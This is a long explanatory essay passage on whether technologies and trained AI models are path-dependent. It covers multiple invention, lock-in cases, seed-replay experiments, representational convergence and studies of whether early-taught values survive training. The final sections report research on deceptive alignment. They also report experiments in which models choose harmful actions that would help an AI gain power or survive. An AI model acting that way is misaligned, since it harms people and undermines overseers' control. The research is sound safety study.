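In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed almost 150 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) argues from such cases that if history were replayed, the same inventions should appear in a very similar order.

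As with animals, a list of matches leaves out everything that only one person discovered. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy therefore looks for studies that counted both repeated and single discoveries. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% had already been beaten to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, rivals pre-empt about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database, more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins. For patents, Clancy estimates that later applicants reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions within a decade, though the data are poor.

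If an idea dropped by its discoverer has a 2 to 3% chance of being rediscovered each year, it has a 54 to 67% chance of going twenty years without being rediscovered. Important ideas attract more people. If their yearly chance of rediscovery is 10%, the chance of going twenty years without it falls to 12%.

*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) examines about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person had made a serious attempt or described a workable mechanism, and in 72 there was more than one success or near-success. The legal scholar Mark Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), arguing that most very important inventions were near-simultaneous. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) examines some of Lemley's examples and finds that none was near-simultaneous. The answer depends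 heavily on how close in date and design two inventions must be to count as the same invention.

Potter's cases also show that simultaneous invention is good evidence an important technology will arrive, but much weaker evidence of what form it will take and almost no evidence of who will control it. Carl Gustaf Patrik de Laval invented a steam turbine in 1882 and Charles Parsons invented a different type in 1884, so steam turbines were coming but their design was not settled. The world would have had telephones without Bell, but who would control them depended on a legal dispute between Bell's company and Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention. The dispute cost millions of dollars before Bell won in 1879.

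Periods of isolation offer a more direct test because they come closer to letting two histories run separately. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. According to research that Clancy reviews, the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike every year until the war ended. American and Soviet mathematicians also specialised in different subjects during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on problems of that type. Yet the sudden arrival of Soviet results around 1990 doesn't seem to have transformed American mathematics. Perhaps both sides had found the most important ideas independently, or those ideas had already crossed the Iron Curtain.

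### The critics' replies

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* compares Mechanize's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI meant to serve individual users, so he has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. He points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the llamas' backs instead of using carts.

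This shows that a society can invent a device independently and then leave it almost unused. People may not have freely chosen to do without carts, since carts may have been of little use on the available routes. Printing is similar. China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed China much less than it changed Europe, partly because a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters and a European one only a few dozen letters.

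The comparison between the Aztecs and Spain also leaves out timing. Spain had ocean-going ships and guns in 1519. The Aztecs might have developed both in a few more centuries. That delay is short compared with 10,000 years of separation, but it helped determine who ruled Mexico.

Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it while it cost more than fossil fuels, and solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, until solar power could compete. Barnett and his co-founders could answer that solar power would have become cheap eventually. But when it becomes cheap affects how much coal people burn in the meantime, and much of the resulting carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A change in timing can therefore have lasting effects even if the technology was inevitable.

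Other critics stress the importance of individuals. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed. The case shows that one person's decision can change the course of history, but it is weak evidence against a claim about which technologies people develop, because nuclear missiles existed whatever Petrov decided.

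Drago's most serious objection is that nothing could refute the thesis. If people give up a technology, defenders of the thesis can say that the technology offered no decisive advantage, and if a technology has not arrived yet, they can say that it will. This is partly fair, since Barnett and colleagues set human cloning aside because too little time has passed, without saying how much would be enough. They could make the thesis testable by stating beforehand how large an advantage must be to count as decisive and how long a delay would count against the thesis.

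Their claim about technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages holds up fairly well against these objections, since it is hard to name one that every country gave up. But the objections do undermine their claim that societies would develop everything in the same order and the same way. Efforts to limit even nuclear weapons probably affected which countries have them, though they did not stop the weapons from existing. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do.

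### A ball added early and a ball added late

Repeated invention concerns whether a technology appears, which is a separate question from whether an early lead over its rivals lasts. A simple model called the Pólya urn helps explain the second. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The balls could stand for customers of two products, with each new customer copying a randomly chosen earlier one.

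*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the main result, which is that the share of red balls eventually settles at a level nobody can predict. If the process starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

Suppose that someone adds a red ball. With r red and b black balls in the urn, the next draw is red with probability r/(r + b), and the red share then rises to (r + 1)/(r + b + 1). Otherwise it falls to r/(r + b + 1). The expected share after the draw is

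r/(r + b) × (r + 1)/(r + b + 1) + b/(r + b) × r/(r + b + 1) = r/(r + b)

which is the share before the draw. The expected final share is therefore always equal to the current one. An extra red ball at the start raises it from 1/2 to 2/3. The same ball added when the urn holds 50 of each colour raises it only to 51/101.

| Balls of each colour when the extra red one goes in | Expected final share of red | Chance that red ends with the majority |
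|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 75% |
| 5 | 54.5% | 62% |
| 50 | 50.5% | 54% |

Adding one red ball at the start changes the expected share of red about 34 times as much as adding it when the urn holds 50 balls of each colour. By then, the urn has a roughly 95% chance of ending between 40% and 60% red, although no single draw decided this. A latecomer can still raise the expected share to 2/3, but must add 50 red balls to do so.

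A small change to the rules makes history irrelevant in the long run. In Bernard Friedman's version, each draw adds several balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other. Pemantle explains that the red share then always approaches one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other.

An early lead can last a very long time even if the theorem guarantees that it eventually fades. If each draw adds three balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, the expected lead in share roughly halves every time the number of balls quadruples. If each draw instead adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, the number of balls must grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰ to halve the lead. Likewise, in a market where a few customers always try the less popular product, an early lead could be certain to fade eventually, but too slowly for this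 to happen in practice.

Reinforcement can also be stronger than in Pólya's urn. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) shows that one technology may then take the whole market, and that the winner depends on what happens early on.

### When popularity improves a technology

W. Brian Arthur's model of two competing techniques has this stronger kind of reinforcement, and a lead of more than twenty adoptions decides the contest. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) attributes the reinforcement to increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more worthwhile as more people adopt it. Engineers learn from experience with the technology, and users benefit from sharing a standard.

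Many technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams, which makes the alternatives more attractive. Early accidents then average out, and someone who knows people's preferences and the costs can predict each technology's share. Under increasing returns, that knowledge isn't enough to predict the outcome, and the winning technology may be worse than the losing one would have become if it had won. A small subsidy cannot rescue a technology that has fallen far behind, and one large enough to do so may drive out the winner.

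Arthur applies this to cars. Steam, electric and petrol engines competed in the 1890s, and petrol seems to have gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Later engineering studies suggested that a fully developed steam car might have done as well. Petrol's victory does not show that it was better from the start, because engineers spent the following decades improving petrol engines and not steam ones. After about a century, petrol's lead has been shrinking as electric cars take sales from petrol cars.

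### The light-water reactor

Nuclear reactors are a higher-stakes test. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry away heat and slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use gas and graphite, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

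According to Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make the gas-graphite design the world standard, but its last export sale was to Spain in 1967. By the end of 1975, light-water reactors dominated the world market, and only Canada's heavy-water reactor remained as a possible competitor.

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) attributes the dominance of light water reactors largely to the United States Navy, which adopted the design early and developed it intensively for submarines. When electricity companies began to buy reactors, light water had a head start, and other designs never caught up. The Navy's choice had little to do with which design would work best in a power station.

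Cowan also reports that engineers consider light water reactors inferior to other designs. That judgement is harder to assess, because it compares a mature technology with alternatives that never received the same investment. But history influenced the outcome as long as another design could have won, whether or not that design was better. The early prospects of gas-cooled reactors make it plausible that one could have.

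Nuclear power may have been inevitable, but the choice of reactor affected how many countries had a civilian reason to enrich uranium. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, while the Canadian design can run on natural uranium. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in, and also the most disputed. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters on his typewriter so that the metal bars would jam less often. Employers bought the machines and typists learned the layout, which gave other manufacturers a reason to copy it. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the story well known as a case where early events left everyone with an inferior standard.

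The evidence that QWERTY is inferior came mainly from comparisons with a rival layout that August Dvorak introduced in 1932. Arthur cites a report that Dvorak's layout is 35% faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that a wartime Navy study favouring Dvorak's layout was badly designed and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than QWERTY typists who received the same amount of extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that QWERTY is about as good as its rivals and that its success in the market was not a costly mistake.

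They seriously weaken the claim that typists are stuck with a bad keyboard, but they don't show that QWERTY would win again if history were replayed. If several layouts work about equally well, performance cannot explain why QWERTY won, and its history matters more. Even David's strict definition of path dependence does not require the outcome to be inefficient.

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection suggests that early accidents last most easily when the alternatives perform about equally well. If a rival keyboard had doubled typing speed, employers would have had a strong reason to pay for retraining, but a small improvement would have given them little reason to switch. Similarly, selection did little to make the BCL-2 proteins alike once they did the required job. Early choices about AI may last longest in features that barely affect how well a system competes.

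### What technology policy can change

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy weighs the evidence for and against a strong role for history. History matters more if inventors explore the enormous number of possible combinations of existing technologies haphazardly, as they do, and if a few inventions gain an early lead, often for accidental reasons, and then attract more investment. But only a small part of those combinations may be useful, people can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes, and inventors can look further ahead than biological evolution can.

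Clancy concludes that policy can probably have a large effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but that major paradigms tend to appear eventually. This is a judgement, since nobody can replay the history of technology to test it. It fits the cases well if "details" includes things as important as the type of reactor or the owner of the telephone network.

### The hardware lottery

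The computer scientist Sara Hooker applied a similar idea to AI in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals in general. Neural networks are her main example. Several researchers independently worked out the standard method for training them between the 1960s and the 1980s, a clear case of multiple discovery. But ordinary processors were poorly suited to the huge number of simple calculations the method requires. The networks became dominant only after about 2012, when researchers ran them on graphics chips developed mainly for video games.

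The transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, benefited from the same chips. Eight researchers at Google published the design in 2017. Earlier language models had mostly processed text one word at a time, but a transformer can process all the words of a training passage in parallel, which graphics chips do well. The transformer then benefited from the kind of increasing returns that Arthur described, because its success led chipmakers and programmers to optimise their products for it, which gave researchers another reason to use it.

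Barnett and colleagues use language models as evidence of inevitability. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model only two years later. Drago points to decisions that made the technology arrive sooner, such as Google's choice to publish the transformer and the donations that founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. Both can be right, since the hardware set the earliest possible date and those decisions affected how soon after that the models appeared.

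Developers have a reason to look for alternatives to the transformer, because its central operation, attention, compares every word with every other. The computation this requires roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length. In 2025 the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot released models, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, that used an operation requiring less computation in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. Alibaba used a similar mixture in its Qwen3.5 models in 2026. The transformer's lead has therefore not prevented change, although these designs modify it more than they replace it.

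The Chinese company MiniMax, by contrast, returned to full attention in its M2 model in October 2025, after using a form of attention that needs less computation in most layers of a model released that January. Its engineers reported that the mixed design did worse on difficult reasoning with many steps and that the software for running it was less mature. The software gap is a result of the transformer's earlier popularity, so, as with steam cars, it is hard to know how well the alternative would have done with equal investment.

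Chips are also less uniform than the hardware lottery might suggest. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of them, alongside chips from Amazon and Nvidia. All these chips are still designed to multiply large tables of numbers quickly. Competition between their makers can lower the price of running a transformer, but it does little for an architecture that would need a different kind of chip.

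## Neural networks trained again from different starting points

Developers can replay the training of a neural network more exactly than biologists can replay evolution. A single number, the random seed, determines all the random numbers a training program uses. Running the program twice with the same seed, data and settings should give the same network, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. A new seed changes the initial weights and the order of the training data, so training the same network with many seeds is a parallel replay experiment.

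### Fifty runs of pretraining

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared 50 pretraining runs on the same collection of English text, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The models were tiny by current standards, with between 14 million and 410 million weights, because training a large model repeatedly costs too much.

At each size, nearly all the runs reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and went through the same stages of learning at about the same time. They agreed less on individual answers, so, as with Lenski's bacteria, overall performance was more repeatable than the details behind it. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between runs with different seeds settled at about 0.5, which means two models give the same answer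 to about 62% of the questions if the four answers are equally common. Models this small often guess, so some of the disagreement may not reflect differences in what they learned.

In two of the ten runs at the largest size, prediction error suddenly jumped and final accuracy was unusually low. Statistics of these runs' weights had begun to differ from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy, so the warning signs were clear mainly in hindsight, like the mutations that made citrate use possible.

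### Restarting from saved points

Developers also save copies of a network during training, which serve the same purpose as Lenski's frozen samples. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) used saved copies to find out when the order of the data stops affecting where training ends up.

They trained an image classifier for *k* steps and made two identical copies. They then finished training each copy on the same images, but in a different random order and with different random alterations to the images. To compare the results, they blended the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions α and tested each blend:

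barrier = highest error of αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ − average error of W₁ and W₂

If every blend works about as well as the two networks, both networks lie in the same connected region of good solutions. If the blends do much worse, a barrier of bad solutions separates them. The researchers counted a barrier below two percentage points as no barrier. They repeated the experiment for many values of *k*.

| Network | Images | When the copies begin to end in the same region |
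|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | From the start |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | After 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | After 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs | After 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs | After 20% |

When the researchers copied the networks before any training, blends of the trained copies did no better than random guessing for all but the smallest network. Copies made later had less training left in which to drift apart, which might have explained the result. To check, the researchers trained later copies of two of the networks for the full length, and the result did not change.

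The region locks in early, by the definition of lock-in used above. The order of the data can lead the network to different regions before that point, but almost never does afterwards. The experiment varied only chance factors, so it doesn't show that a deliberate change, such as new data or a new scoring rule, would fail to move the network later on. Two networks in the same region can still give different answers.

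Conversely, two networks in different regions may do the same thing. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes a network's position in the space of possible weights but not what it computes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that networks of the same design often reach the same region from different starting weights, once researchers have undone such swaps.

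For larger models, much of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned large image models many times from the same pretrained weights and averaged the resulting weights. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single model, which would be very unlikely if the loss were much higher between the models' weights. In those cases, pretraining had apparently determined which region of weight space the fine-tuned models would end up in.

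### Equal scores and different rules

Fine-tuned language models have not always been so uniform. In 2020 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers also tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

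Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues later applied the blending test to models of this kind. The models fell into groups with barriers between them. One group relied mostly on whether the two sentences contained the same words, while another relied more on grammar. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) mentions a proof that models work by different mechanisms if no straight path of good solutions can connect them. This result can only be true after allowing for swapped neurons.

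BERT is long obsolete, and current models handle sentences like these easily. The disagreement between seeds in *PolyPythias* is more recent, but it also comes from small models. The general problem doesn't depend on model size, because a test cannot distinguish between two rules that give the same answers to all its questions. Similarly, the evolved BCL-2 proteins looked equivalent until researchers selected them for a new function.

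### Do different models converge on one picture of the world?

Companies' models differ in much more than their seeds, so comparing them is more like comparing anoles on different islands. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called the input's representation, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues propose that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that a single reality lies behind what we perceive.

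They give three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The first reason resembles the simulations in which lineages became more alike when a body part had to meet more requirements.

To compare an image model with a language model, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. Better language models generally matched image models more closely. The highest average overlap was 16%, compared with about 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 16% is a lot.

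Several papers in 2026 examined this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when there is no relationship. They shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions to see what scores chance would produce, and corrected for this. After the correction, the correlation between the language models' ability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85.

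*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also found that image and language models share far fewer neighbours in a larger collection of pictures. Among only 1,024 pictures, two models may both match one car with another because there are few cars to choose from. When the team searched 15 million pictures, the overlap fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of language models and pairs of image models still overlapped by 35% to 62% in the larger collections. Image and language models continued to agree when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of pictures as neighbours. So the two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

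Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no longer followed the original trend towards closer matches. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to short, uninformative captions. With careful descriptions written by people, language models that scored higher on general knowledge again matched image models better, even after the team cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Scores on mathematics problems had no significant relationship with how well the models matched. The overlap reached just over 30%, well below the roughly 50% for two models of the same kind.

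The choice of measurement strongly affects the result. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that correcting for the quirks of individual captions changes which models appear most similar, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what the models are supposedly converging to. There is good evidence that models converge on broad categories, but not that they converge on a single shared representation. None of these studies tested whether models converge on values, and two models could agree on which pictures show a car and still differ about when to deceive a user.

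### Translating between models

Models that process only text are more alike. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that translates one model's representations of texts into another's. The program learns from a separate collection of representations for each model and never sees the same text in both forms. Its translations must be indistinguishable from the second model's own representations, and translating them back must recover the originals.

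The team tested whether the translated version of a text was closer to the correct match than to any other of about 8,000 candidates. On the kind of text used in training, it was for 82 to 100% of texts, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, the success rate ranged from 100% for some pairs to 1% for another. The models therefore do share structure, but some of it doesn't extend far beyond the kind of text used in training.

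Three of the five models in the main comparison were also built on the same earlier model, BERT. Comparing their representations directly, without translation, matched at least 99% of texts correctly. Between models that were built on different earlier models, direct comparison matched almost none, but the translation program still succeeded. Those pairs are better evidence for convergence, although all the models had learned from human writing.

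### The same mistakes and the same metaphors

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so shared mistakes are better evidence that they are alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of results, among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, among 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

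Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs were different. If this trend continues, using several companies' models to check one another will give less protection than it seems to.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would often choose the same one. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing an error. Either effect could explain part of the agreement, and a faulty key could also explain part of its increase with accuracy.

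Different models give similar answers even to open-ended requests, which have no correct answer that could make them agree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were with a program that scores texts with identical representations as 1. The average similarity between different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored below 0.2. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

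In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request typically scored about 0.7. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these did, so some of the effect remains. They also note that the original study had no human answers for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett made that comparison on creative tasks and found that language models' answers were much more alike than people's.

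The most famous example from *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave a nearly identical request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried. Changing the wording of the request reliably produced more varied answers, so the models can produce other metaphors but seldom do by default.

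### How much of the convergence is independent?

Training text can explain why different language models compare time to a river, without a theory of converging intelligence. People have made the comparison since antiquity, and every large language model has learned from text that contains it. Models can resemble each other independently because they describe the same world. Resemblance doesn't count as independent if it arises because they learned from the same text, because their developers use the same methods, or because one learned from another's output.

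Some evidence points to independent convergence. In a 2015 experiment that Huh and colleagues describe, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a simple adapter to connect the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another. The two networks had learned from different collections of photographs, but the combined network worked well. Huh's team also worked out how similar colours are, once from how often they appear near each other in photographs and once from how words for colours appear in text. Both methods gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive. These results concern basic features of the visible world, where separate training has the least room to produce different results.

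Other evidence suggests that models agree because they have common sources. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would be enough to produce the broad agreement between image and language models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that similar answers could come from shared data or from AI-written text in the training data, but they did not test either explanation. Developers do train models on other models' output. In 2023, Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca by fine-tuning a Meta model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two models, but a hidden one seems more likely than coincidence.

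Statistics on existing models cannot separate these causes well. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, having the same developer accounted for only two to seven percentage points of agreement on the multiple-choice questions. That doesn't rule out common sources, because rival companies also use much of the same web text. A better test would be to train models of the same design on collections of text that do not overlap, all written before AI-generated text became common, and see how similar they became.

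Why models become alike matters for anyone who wants to influence AI early. If it is because they all learn about the same world, training will tend to erase one developer's peculiarities wherever they reduce performance. If it is because they learn from the same text, changing that text could affect many companies' models at once, and later models trained on their output could inherit the effect.

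### High and low path dependence in training

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger contrasts two ways training might work. Training has high path dependence if different runs can produce very different models, depending on what each learns first, and low path dependence if all runs produce much the same model whatever happens during training.

A companion post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, describes the consequences of high and low path dependence. If path dependence is high, the mechanisms a network develops early tend to survive, so developers can check a model halfway through training and correct it while it is still fairly simple. But two companies that follow slightly different procedures may get models with different goals, even if one of them has found a safe method. If path dependence is low, a safe method is easier to copy,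 but early corrections do little, because better mechanisms that develop later can replace the ones a developer checked.

The post also describes an intermediate case, similar to a rugged landscape, in which a small early intervention fades almost completely but a strong enough one lasts until the end of training. Testing only the small intervention would wrongly suggest that early training has no lasting effect.

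The post leaves open which description is right, and the experiments on seeds suggest that the answer depends on the feature. Accuracy and the timing of the main stages of learning vary little between runs, as low path dependence predicts. But the region where a network ends up, and sometimes the rule it follows in unfamiliar cases, can depend on chance events early in training. Readers disagreed along similar lines. One mentioned induction heads, small mechanisms that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, which form at about the same point in models of many sizes. Another cited a study of "ossification", in which earlier training can make a network worse at learning from new data.

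Another reader suggested that path dependence may also vary between training methods. If so, developers could partly choose how much it affects their models. They would want more of it if they trusted an early safety check and wanted its results to last, and less if they expected to discover mistakes later and need to undo them.

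## Whether values taught early survive later training

The seed experiments varied only random factors. To test whether a deliberate early change lasts, researchers alter what a network learns first, train it further, and measure how much of the change remains.

### Blurred photographs

A child born with a cataract may never see well with that eye, even after surgery, because parts of the visual system develop properly only during a critical period early in life. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated this in neural networks. They trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs, but blurred every photograph for the first part of training. They then used sharp photographs for another 160 epochs (passes through the whole collection), which gave the network ample time to finish learning.

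If the photographs stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one that had seen only sharp photographs. In the worst cases, it made three times as many errors. A shorter period of blur did the most damage around epoch 30, while the network was improving quickly, and little or none later in training.

Networks soon recovered fully from other early handicaps, such as upside-down photographs or scrambled object names, once the researchers corrected the problem. Even random noise did less harm than blur. The researchers think this is because a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred photographs that the world has no fine detail.

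When a network was trained on blurred photographs, its answers depended mainly on the weights in its top layer, because the middle layers had no detail to process. If training switched to sharp photographs early enough, the middle layers became important again. After the first phase of learning, the balance between layers hardly changed, much as early steps in an embryo's development become entrenched.

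It isn't obvious which of these results applies to values. Values affect what a model does with what it perceives, so they may be more like the scrambled names, which the networks easily unlearned, than like the blur. Experiments on language models test this more directly.

### Changing the text a model learns from

Developers usually let a model learn from almost everything on the web and then train it out of bad habits. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent the habits from forming. A program scored the training text by how well it fitted human preferences, and the model learned to predict text together with its score, so the researchers could later ask for high-scoring text. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback.

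In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added safety measures to the pretraining of a model with 1.7 billion weights. They used another model to rewrite harmful web pages so that they explained the harm, producing 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of new text. They also added conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and marked dangerous passages with a warning so that the model could steer away from similar text when it answered. Attempts to get harmful output succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% without these measures. Timing mattered for at least one of these measures, because when a model learned the warning marker only during fine-tuning, the marker stopped working after further fine-tuning on harmless material.

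*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test of survival, using knowledge rather than values. The researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents without reducing the models' general abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models remained substantially resistant through as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models could withstand if developers had suppressed the knowledge after pretraining. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

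Post-training also leaves most of what a model does know in place. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2026) reports low to moderate forgetting overall when developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. But ignorance is probably easier to preserve than a value, because a model needs a lot of new information to fill a gap in its knowledge, whereas it may be able to change its priorities using only what it already knows.

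### Stories about AI

Web text contains many stories and essays in which AI systems deceive or overpower people. A model trained to predict such text might behave the same way when someone addresses it as an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. Two of the models received extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either badly or well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but would help an AI gain power or survive.

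| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices in scenarios the extra documents covered | Harmful choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, which included about two million conversations. Afterwards, with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action in 34% of the covered scenarios, and the model trained on good examples did so in 9%. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of it survived, although the added instruction makes the two measurements slightly different. The model trained on bad examples ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, so the values that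 remain after post-training can differ from the ones developers taught early.

The good examples did not have to come early in pretraining. When the team added them only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model chose the harmful action in 15% of cases after post-training, compared with 13% when the team included them throughout. The models were small, the team trained each only once, and the post-training left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that is now common at leading companies.

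OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers trained one copy on good examples and another on bad ones, and left a third alone. All three then learned mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On the original scenarios they still differed in the expected order, though by less than before. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same. When the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, the three did not differ significantly on average.

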